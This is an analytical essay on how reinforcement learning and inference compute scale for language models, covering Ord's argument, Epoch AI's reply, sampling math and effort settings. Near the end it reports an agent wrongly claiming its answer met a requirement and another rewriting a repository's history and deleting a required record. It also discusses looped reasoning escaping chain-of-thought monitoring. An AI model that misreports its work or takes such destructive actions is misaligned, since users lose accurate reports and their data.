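Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1. One shows the model's pass@1 accuracy on AIME rising with RL training compute, and the other shows it rising with inference compute per problem. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, with the numbers removed, and the points in each chart lie close to a straight line. OpenAI gave no figures for the lines and wrote only that performance improves consistently with both kinds of compute, and that the constraints differ substantially from those on pretraining.

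Ord reads each horizontal axis as covering a factor of almost exactly 100:

| What increases 100 times | AIME accuracy, as Ord reads it | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | about 20% to 80% | 30 |
| RL compute | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 |

The RL line is about half as steep on a logarithmic compute axis, so the same rise in accuracy takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% took 100 times the inference compute, so it would take about 10,000 times the RL compute. In general, a gain that takes f times the inference compute takes about f² times the RL compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raises accuracy about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

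The rounded readings in the table give a smaller number. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times as much compute. A chart from the launch of o3 gives a figure closer to Ord's rule. On another version of AIME, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, which implies about 7,400 times as much for 60 points. OpenAI's presenters didn't explain the chart's horizontal axis, but Epoch AI also thinks it shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and such a large gap in compute would be very unlikely if the axis included pretraining.

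Ord also compares released models. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o1 needs roughly three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts. o3 in turn needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. This second comparison fits the rule only if OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold again, and it hasn't published the figure for GPT-5.

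According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model. If so, better pretraining doesn't confound comparisons between these models, though better training problems and algorithms still could.

The inference half of the rule has broader support than the RL half, which rests on one company's results in one mathematics competition. Ord finds a similar rise from 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another AIME test, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For some other models and tests, scores level off earlier or rise more slowly.

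A straight line on such a chart can look more impressive than it is. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, points out that every equal step up takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Running a model hundreds of times and keeping the best answer produces a similar line, so a straight line isn't evidence that a method is better than brute force.

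### From 10,000 to a million

Ord then estimates how much RL compute it would take to match the progress that pretraining used to bring. OpenAI used about 100 times as much pretraining compute for each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Ord cites estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Squaring 1,000 gives a millionfold increase in RL compute to match one of those steps.

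This figure depends on several assumptions:

- Each o1 chart covers a factor of 100, and its few points are accurate enough to give a slope.
- The slopes for AIME also hold for other tasks, other developers and newer training methods.
- The trend continues far beyond the range of the charts. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so harder tests would have to show the same pattern once a model had mastered the old ones.
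- The exchange rate between inference and training compute applies to current language models.
- Gains from RL can stand in for gains from pretraining, even though pretraining covers far more subjects.

Ord's figure of a million depends heavily on the exchange rate between training and inference compute. At the Hex rate that Aschenbrenner used, 10 times the training is worth 16 times the inference, so 100 times the training is worth 256 times the inference. Squaring 256 gives about 65,000 times the RL compute, a fifteenth of Ord's figure. That would still be a very poor return compared with pretraining, so Ord's general point is less sensitive to the exchange rate than his figure is.

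### Better answers and longer answers

To separate the two effects of RL, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model it started from. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. The older model's score fell slightly below the line. Ord credits that gap to RL and the rest of the climb along the line to longer answers:

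| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Ho and Berg compared the same two models and attributed the gains roughly equally to training and thinking, but they counted any gain from the longer answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes with extended thinking off as a gain from training. Ord's method removes this difference in length, which is one reason he finds a smaller effect from training.

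However, his split also depends on measuring the RL gain at the older model's short length. In an invented example, the older model scores 50% with short answers and would score 55% with answers 30 times as long, because it can't make good use of the extra length. The reasoning model scores 56% with short answers and 84% with long ones. The total gain is 34 points. If RL is measured at the short length, it adds 6 points and longer answers add the other 28. If the older model's answers are lengthened first, that adds 5 points and RL adds the other 29.

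Ord's figures show that users get only a small part of the improvement unless they also pay for longer answers. They don't show that RL was unimportant, and Ord writes that RL unlocked the ability to use long chains of thought.

### How little a model learns from each answer

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord offers a possible reason for the poor returns. He measures how much information, in bits, a model receives for each token it processes in training. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

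In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but text is fairly predictable, so Ord estimates that a model late in training gets about 3 bits from each token. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats, or 2.8 bits, is close to that estimate.

In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model gets at most one bit of information from a whole answer, and gets that much only if it succeeds half the time. For a problem it solves in 1% of attempts, the average is 0.08 bits. Ord assumes that a long chain of thought has more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For long software tasks, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, or less than a millionth of a bit per token. He estimates that the information gained per hour of training falls by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

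These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against relying on them too heavily. A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit. Knowing whether a solution worked is also nearly always useful, unlike the exact wording of a hasty web comment. Much of the pretraining figure is noise. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, even a perfect predictor would still have 1.69 of Chinchilla's 1.94 nats of loss per token. That leaves about 0.36 bits per token to learn, which would narrow the gap by a factor of nearly eight.

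This argument has a more basic problem as an explanation of the o1 charts. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same lesson, its line would start further to the right but rise just as steeply. The slope would be lower only if RL became less efficient as training continued.

Growing answers could cause this poor scaling. R1-Zero's answers lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so each step took more compute than the last, and total compute grew with the square of the number of steps. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of steps, it rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute as it would if answers stayed the same length. Ord has since accepted that the information argument explains only part of the poor scaling.

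Ord also expects RL to make models narrower. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at the games they practised, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Developers choose the tasks for RL, whereas pretraining covers thousands of subjects they never had in mind. He therefore expects new models to have fewer unexpected abilities, and thinks benchmark gains will be a weaker indicator of performance on other tasks.

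Some developers disagree. In Patel's podcast discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that RL already generalises in practice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (February 2026) that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over substantially to tasks that no program can check. Neither gave measurements, and Tan and colleagues' experiments, in which mathematics training barely helped with coding or science, fit Ord's prediction better. But those experiments trained on only one subject, and Amodei expects generalisation to come from training on many subjects, as it did in pretraining.

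### The cost of the next tenfold increase

Even with poor returns, RL was a bargain at first. Ord supposes that the RL for o1 took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The tenfold increase for o3 then raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. His example continues like this:

| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
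|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. After that, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies the compute for the whole training run by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached equal RL and pretraining compute in July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind.

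Ord estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by up to about 500,000, which he rounds to a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs. Using a million times as much training compute would mean replacing every GPU with five 200,000-GPU data centres and using five years of the world's electricity.

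Inference compute, by contrast, is a recurring cost. If each answer needs 30 times as many tokens, running the model costs 30 times as much for as long as people use it that way, and the total rises with the number of customers. Ord notes that leading developers were already paying more to run their models than to train them.

That last point also gives them a reason to continue with RL. By Ord's rule, a developer can get the same improvement from ten times as much RL or three times as many tokens. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the extra RL adds 4.5 times the original training cost, while the extra tokens add twice the cost of running the model. RL is then cheaper if the developer expects running the model to cost more than 2.25 times as much as training it did. For the next tenfold increase in RL, the threshold is about four times. A very popular model could pass both thresholds,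 so RL can remain worthwhile long after its cost becomes significant.

The 5.5-fold increase also applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs were a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. If the final run were 10% of the total, making it 5.5 times as large would raise the total by 45%, assuming the developer's experiments didn't grow too.

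RL should still get some of the training compute even if its slope is low. Suppose that accuracy rises with the logarithm of both pretraining and RL compute, and that the two gains add up. On Ord's figures, six tenfold increases in RL compute match two in pretraining compute, so RL has a third of pretraining's slope. The best share of the training budget for RL is then 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, however large the budget.

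The chess models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* had a similar best share, between 20% and 28%, although for any one model it started lower and rose with the budget. The agreement may be a coincidence, since those models had less than a billion parameters. But if 25% is about right, a developer that divides its compute equally has already exceeded the best share, at least for tasks that pretraining could also improve.

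### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this view. Epoch agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL. It also agrees that RL opens up harder tasks largely by letting models use longer outputs productively. But many of those tasks were out of reach before RL, no matter how much inference compute a model used.

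Epoch's first objection is that the evidence for the 10,000-fold rule is limited to a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. Scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see, and better training methods can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the ScaleRL recipe as with GRPO. If the slope of OpenAI's RL line doubled, it would match that of the inference line, and 100 times the inference would be worth about 100 times the RL instead of 10,000. The ScaleRL runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, so they show only that the slope can vary this much. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

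Amodei's account of Anthropic's results is even more favourable. In the February interview he said that the company saw "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training", with performance on a wide variety of tasks rising linearly with the logarithm of training time. But Ord's lines are also straight, so he and Amodei could disagree only about the slope, and Amodei gave no figures for it.

Epoch's other objection is that the cost of inference falls over time. Developers train small models to imitate larger ones, make models reason more concisely, and find ways to run them with less computation. Chips also improve. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens was more expensive, so the total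 price fell only about threefold, a rate equivalent to fivefold over a full year.

Epoch estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range using the prices of running knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Ord had expected a slower fall, of about fourfold a year. In January 2025, he noted that one version of o3 cost about $3,000 to solve an ARC-AGI puzzle that a person would solve for $3, and calculated that closing this gap would take five years. At Epoch's rates, it would take three to just over four years.

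Falling prices help most with older abilities. *The Price of Progress* also reports that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks has required more costly models. If each advance needs more inference than the last, the newest abilities can stay expensive even as older ones become cheap.

On Ord's figures, a GPT-sized jump takes 1,000 times the inference compute. If prices fall 5 to 10 times a year, the same budget would cover that after three to 4.3 years, so progress would be steady without rising costs. This calculation is generous, because prices fall partly through better training, which the extra inference compute is supposed to replace. Epoch adds that the fall might slow, since very small models may never be good agents. It also says that imitating a larger model helps more on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

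### The prediction and the models of 2026

Ord thought another tenfold increase in RL after GPT-5 might bring one more jump in reasoning, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Epoch AI had made a milder forecast in May 2025. It expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and then to grow only as fast as overall training compute.

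In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord thought developers could scale up RL by about another factor of 10 before it matched pretraining, and could afford a further factor of 10 after that. He expected a small slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one only from 2027.

There are no public figures for the RL compute behind the leading models of 2026, so the evidence is indirect. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, the best score on its index of model capabilities was still rising by 14 points a year, the same linear trend as since late 2024. That rules out a sharp general slowdown soon after GPT-5. It doesn't refute Ord's revised forecast, which starts in 2027. The index also measures only what models can do, so it would not show a rise in the cost of achieving those results.

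Pretraining may also be contributing again. Ord argued that developers were running out of ways to use training compute, but he assumed that pretraining had stalled. GPT-5 seemed to support him. Transformer, a publication about AI, calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to stay on the trend of earlier GPT models, but OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-5's predecessor. By early 2026, however, SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, and Amodei said that pretraining was still bringing gains at Anthropic. Continued progress this year therefore can't be used to judge how much more RL alone can achieve.

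RL scaling could continue after RL compute matches pretraining compute, though perhaps more slowly. RL compute grew tenfold in about four months between o1 and o3. *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train leading language models grows about 5 times a year, which means a tenfold increase takes 17 months. If RL compute can grow no faster than this once it matches pretraining, gains from scaling it would arrive about a quarter as fast as they did between o1 and o3.

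So far, customers have paid for the extra inference. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel* (2026), Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, estimated that a megawatt of computing capacity has a basic cost of $10 million to $15 million and brings Anthropic up to $50 million in revenue. Ord doubts that consumers would accept much higher prices. Someone who pays about a dollar a day for an AI subscription won't pay $1,000 a day for answers that take 1,000 times the compute, though a business might for some kinds of work.

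A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, the industry could supply 30 times as many tokens, the increase Ord found on MATH, in a little over two years, and a thousand times as many in about four and a half.

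## How far performance rises with inference compute

The o1 chart that Ord used to measure the return on inference compute covers one model and one way of using that compute, a longer chain of thought. Developers can also sample many answers and choose among them, search through partial solutions, or divide a task among several copies of a model. These methods have different limits, so the o1 chart is a poor guide to the gains from inference compute in general.

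### Four ways to use more compute

The simplest method is to run the model many times on the same problem. The attempts can run at the same time, so together they take no longer than one, but no attempt can build on another.

A guided search checks partial solutions and drops the bad ones early. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in a million tries (2^20), so independent sampling would take about 20 million steps on average. If a checker could tell after each step whether that step was right, the model would need an average of two tries per step, or about 40 steps. Real checkers for unfinished work are much less reliable, and the advantage over independent sampling shrinks quickly as reliability falls.

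A model can search within a single long chain of thought, trying an approach, finding a problem and going back, without an outside checker. But it generates tokens one after another, so a chain ten times as long takes about ten times as long to finish.

Users now control how long a model reasons through an effort setting. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models come in three sizes with five or six settings each. Developers can implement the same labels in quite different ways, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow a keyword in its instructions. For Qwen3, the software interrupts the model when its thinking budget runs out. Kimi K3's developer penalised attempts that went over a token budget during training.

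The fourth method uses several agents, each with its own context. GPT-5.6 has an "Ultra" mode that splits work among four subagents. Raschka expects this mode to score about the same as the highest single-agent setting, because the subagents mainly speed up the work.

### The sampling curve

Independent sampling has the simplest mathematics. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

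pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of success, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63% and 500 give 99%. For any small p, the chance is about 63% after 1/p attempts and about 95% after 3/p.

For one problem, success goes from unlikely to nearly certain over a fairly narrow range of k. A benchmark behaves differently because its problems vary in difficulty. The table below compares two invented benchmarks on which a model scores 20% with one attempt. On the first, the model has a 20% chance on every problem. On the second, some problems are easy, but the model has less than a 1% chance on about a third of the problems and less than a 0.01% chance on a tenth.

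| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, equal difficulty (invented) | Unsolved, mixed difficulty (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% |
| 100 | about 0% | 29% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 16% |
| 10,000 | about 0% | 9% |

In the mixed case, each further tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share of unsolved problems to about 56% of its previous value. This share follows a power law, although the chance of failure on any single problem does not. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and failed those with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. In this example, the share of problems with p below x is x^0.25, so the unsolved share falls roughly as k^−0.25.

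The general version uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and a controls how many problems have success rates near zero. Averaging (1 − p)^k over a Beta distribution gives an unsolved share that falls as k^−a once k is large. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* credits Brown and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues with finding that real benchmarks fit this pattern. It also warns that putting a model's average success rate into the formula for a single problem always gives too high a forecast. In the table, the forecast after 100 attempts would be a perfect score, while the true figure is 71%.

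The exponent a depends on the mix of problems as much as on the model. A benchmark with many nearly impossible problems gives a shallow curve, and removing those problems makes the same model's curve steeper. An exponent measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of the exponent on another.

Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter base model that solved 9.9% of their training problems with one attempt and 67.2% within 256. If every problem had been equally hard, 256 attempts would have solved all of them. A Beta distribution that matches both figures has an a of about 0.22, so ten times as many attempts should cut the unsolved share from 33% to about 20%.

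That forecast assumes the pattern also holds for success rates too low for 256 attempts to reveal. A Beta distribution treats every problem as eventually solvable, but a benchmark may include some that the model would not solve in any practical number of attempts. The failure rate would then level off at those problems' share of the benchmark. Nobody can see this floor in advance, because a problem the model has a one in 30 billion chance of solving and one it can never solve both produce only failures.

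### Recognising a correct answer

A high pass@k is useful only if someone or something can pick out the correct answer from the k attempts. A program can do this for mathematical proofs written in a formal language, and a good set of tests can nearly do so for software, but most tasks have no such check.

Even a small error rate in the checker puts a limit on repeated sampling. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct answer and also accepts a fraction f of wrong ones. If the user takes the first answer it accepts, the chance that this answer is correct approaches:

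p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If 1% of attempts are correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, an accepted answer has about a 50% chance of being right. With enough attempts, the checker will almost certainly accept something, but the extra attempts don't improve those odds. On a harder problem, where only 0.1% of attempts are correct, the chance falls to 9%. The checker has to be more accurate when correct answers are rarer, so one that works well on ordinary problems can accept mostly wrong answers on the problems that need the most attempts.

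A reward model gives each answer a score, and the user keeps the one with the highest score out of N. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, looked at how that best score grows. In one example, they had a small Llama model complete a partial solution to an AIME problem 5,000 times and scored the results. The scores as a whole were irregular, but the highest ones closely followed the upper end of a normal distribution. If that holds, the expected best score is:

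μ + σ × E(N)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the fitted normal distribution, and E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. E(N) is 1.5 for ten draws, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the last. A developer can estimate μ and σ from a small sample and work out whether more draws are worth running.

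Li and colleagues also turned this into a search method. The model writes several partial solutions and completes each of them a few times. The program estimates which partial solution would give the highest score with many more completions, then spends the rest of the budget on that one. For the same compute, this method found higher-scoring answers than drawing N complete answers from scratch.

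A reward model can give wrong answers high scores, and a search that gets better at finding high scores also gets better at finding those wrong answers. DeepSeek had a version of this problem during training with its preference rewards.

Majority voting needs no checker, but its accuracy levels off much earlier. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of attempts. If no wrong answer turns up in more than 10% of attempts, enough votes raise the model's accuracy to nearly 100%. But if 40% of attempts give the same wrong answer, enough votes lower its accuracy to nearly zero.

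Majority voting stops improving once there are enough attempts to identify the model's most common answer to each problem. Its accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which that answer is correct. Voting therefore removes occasional errors but doesn't help when the model rarely finds the correct answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct answer, but majority voting will almost certainly select a wrong one.

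### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Researchers first measured in games how much thinking can replace training. The Hex result that Aschenbrenner used comes from experiments Andy Jones published in 2021. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, described a much larger effect in poker. According to Fast Company Middle East, he said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds in a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

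Games are unusually good for this kind of exchange. The program knows the rules exactly and can tell who has won, so it has the perfect checker that most language tasks lack. The figures for language models are less favourable than the one for Hex. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that cutting training compute to a tenth takes about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. That agrees with what Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023. The estimates that Ord cites are slightly higher again:

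| Source of the rate | Inference compute to replace 10 times the training | Inference compute to replace 100 times the training |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 16 times | about 250 times |
| MIRI | 25 times | about 630 times |
| Estimates cited by Ord | about 32 times | 1,000 times |

Replacing training compute with inference compute lowers the total only if people use the model little. At MIRI's rate, a developer who trains with a tenth of the compute needs 25 times as much for inference. The total falls only if inference over the model's lifetime would otherwise have taken less than about 4% as much compute as training. For a heavily used model, the opposite exchange is better. Training with ten times the compute lowers the total if lifetime inference would otherwise have taken more than about nine times the original training compute.

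The rates also hold only over a limited range. MIRI finds that scores level off past a certain number of tokens for models from every period it examined. It also finds that models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget, so a weak model cannot match the best one by using more tokens. Larger models gain more per token on hard, long tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones.

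This difference explains the best-known result in favour of small models. In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that a small model can beat one 14 times as large for the same total compute (recounted in *Test-time compute*, a history of the subject). They got this result on problems that the small model already solved some of the time, using methods that included search guided by a model that scores each step.

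The sampling curve shows why that condition matters. A model with 14 times the parameters of a smaller one uses 14 times the compute per token, so the small model can generate 14 answers with the compute the large model uses for one answer of the same length. If the large model solves a problem half the time, the small model can match it with 14 attempts and a perfect checker if it succeeds on just 4.8% of attempts. At 10% per attempt, the small model would solve the problem 77% of the time, but at 0.1% it would solve it only 1.4% of the time, far less often than the large model.

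A developer who knows that users will sample repeatedly can plan for it before pretraining. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, from April 2026, adds a term for the number of attempts to Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the negative logarithm of the chance of success within k attempts. G and γ describe how L depends on k, as A and α describe how it depends on model size, N. One attempt takes about 2N FLOP per token, so a fixed inference budget C_inf allows k = C_inf/(2N) attempts. A larger N shrinks the second term but allows fewer attempts, which increases the last term. If training compute is also fixed, the best model is smaller and trained on more data than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends.

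The study fitted this formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Its main forecast set the inference budget to the compute used in one pass through the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which is enough for 70 attempts by a one-billion-parameter model. The recommended model sizes were even smaller under a second method, which predicts accuracy directly from a Beta distribution of difficulty. The researchers then trained small models on far more data than usual, and these outperformed models that followed Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. The advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning, although models trained this way were harder to fine-tune.

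All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple enough for models that small, so the forecasts for large training runs are long extrapolations. The calculation also counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, so a developer without a good checker would get less from the extra attempts and should prefer a larger model than the formula suggests.

### Budgets larger than those used in training

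RL teaches a model to use chains of thought up to some length. A model trained with chains of up to 100,000 tokens might keep improving when given a million, or it might gain nothing. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls continued improvement past the per-task compute used in training "compute extrapolation".

Tillman sets the boundary, C99, so that a few unusually long training tasks can't move it much. Tasks that each used C99 or less account for 99% of the training compute, so the model has learned very little from longer tasks. Two numbers describe how well a method extrapolates.

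The ceiling is the multiple of C99 at which performance stops rising. If a model improves up to 20 times C99 and no further, its ceiling is 20. The slope, s, compares the improvement past C99 with what the earlier trend would have given:

score at C = f(C99) + s × (f(C) − f(C99))

Here f is the curve fitted to scores below C99. In a hypothetical example, a model's score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute and reaches 60% at C99. On the same trend, it would reach 80% at 100 times C99. If it reaches 70% instead, it has made half the expected gain, so s is 0.5. Tillman expects the slope to fall as compute moves further from the boundary.

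Tillman thinks the first reasoning models, such as o1 and R1, had almost no compute extrapolation. R1-Zero's score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the model's length limit, which is consistent with this view because it suggests that the old limit had been holding the model back. But DeepSeek kept training the model under the new limit, so the jump doesn't show how the earlier version would have scored with the longer limit.

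Tillman thinks developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some subjects. MIRI's finding that the largest useful token budget has grown over time indirectly supports this. But that budget would also grow if developers simply trained with longer chains of thought. To distinguish the two explanations, outsiders would need to know how much compute each model used per task in training, which developers don't publish.

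Performance will probably rise further with inference compute in some areas than in others. A model that works far past its usual length has to judge whether it is getting closer to a solution. Tillman expects this to be easiest in mathematics and computer security, where a proved lemma or a working piece of an attack is clear progress. It should be harder in tasks where small improvements in quality are difficult to see. Better context management and training models to work in groups should also let performance rise further.

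How much a training-based forecast leaves out depends heavily on compute extrapolation. If a model's ceiling is close to 1, its developer has already seen roughly the best it can do on one chain of thought, and only more training can improve on that. If the ceiling is 1,000, a customer with a large budget can get results that never occurred during training. Evaluators would then need to test the model at different inference budgets, as the AI Security Institute has done in an experiment.

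Independent sampling avoids the boundary. A developer can draw a million answers from a model trained on groups of eight answers, and the sampling curve still applies. The limits are the supply of good checkers and the number of problems whose success rate is too low for more samples to help.

### Computation that leaves no text

Token count is the usual measure of how long a model reasons. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looped transformers, in its Astra model. This design makes token count a less reliable measure. Another article from the same period, *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers*, described a change across the industry.

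An ordinary transformer passes each token through its stack of layers once. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces the next token, so it can use more compute on a difficult token without generating extra text. The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token no longer holds, because the model uses some parameters more than once per token. If half of a network's layers ran four times each, every token would take 2.5 times the usual compute, and counting tokens would not reveal the increase.

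Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that recurrent depth applies to only part of Astra and can reduce the compute needed per prompt, either because a smaller network that loops can do the work of a larger one or because the model needs fewer written steps. The experts worry that reasoning inside the loops doesn't appear in the chain of thought, which developers read to catch unwanted behaviour. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stays readable.

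Tillman lists the number of loops alongside chain length and the number of agents as things a model can learn to use during training. Each could have its own ceiling. OpenAI hasn't published scores for Astra with different numbers of loops, so there is no public estimate of how much extra loops improve performance.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

More thinking sometimes makes answers worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. Gema and colleagues (2025) produced this effect deliberately by adding distractions to easy problems. In one kind of problem, a person has an apple and an orange, and the model must count the fruit despite also being given an irrelevant probability. The answer is two, but some models became more likely to use the probability in their answer as their chains of thought grew longer. Performance in such cases is limited by the model's ability to ignore irrelevant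 information, and a longer chain gives it more chances to fail.

Longer reasoning can also make models worse at recognising that a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models recognised this 77.1% of the time when they had to answer directly. When they were instructed to reason at four increasing lengths, the figure fell to 66.5%, 64.7%, 64.4% and 62.1%. The same instructions changed accuracy by less than two points on comparison questions that did have an answer.

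Most of that fall came from going from no written reasoning to a little. Longer reasoning lowered the figure by only about four more points. So the result is evidence that reasoning makes a model more likely to give some answer, but weaker evidence that each additional step does more harm.

Poor perception can also limit the gains from more inference compute. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, gave two models 200 six-step questions at low and high effort. OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. The suggested explanation is that a model considers more details of an image at high effort, and any details it misreads cause errors in the rest of its reasoning.

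Gemini's fall from 31 correct answers to 16 is probably too large to be chance. The differences between types of apparatus are less certain, because each type had only ten questions. Sol rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums, and fell from 70% to 50%, a difference of two questions, on those about stress in transparent materials.

### When it mainly adds cost

Sun and colleagues checked whether models at high effort still solved the tasks they had solved at low effort. They tested eight models on mathematics, science questions and two sets of agent tasks. At its highest setting, every model failed some command-line tasks that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from "high" to "xhigh" on these tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

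When an agent solves a task at low effort but fails it at high effort, this is only weak evidence that longer thinking hurts, because each agent had one run per task and setting. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at low effort and a 60% chance at high effort. One run at each setting will produce a success at low effort and a failure at high effort 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4), even though more effort helps. Sun and colleagues analysed four runs per task on another software benchmark and found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. The data do show that the highest setting often brings little or no gain.

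Higher reasoning effort costs more. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, and the average number of model calls nearly doubled. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model, solved at every setting, it made four times as many calls with no reasoning as with low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

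Much of the additional work at high effort went into checking, which helps only if the model checks for the right things. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the answer failed the benchmark's test of that requirement. The low-effort run passed. On another task, which was to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep. Both models were limited by their understanding of what counted as success.

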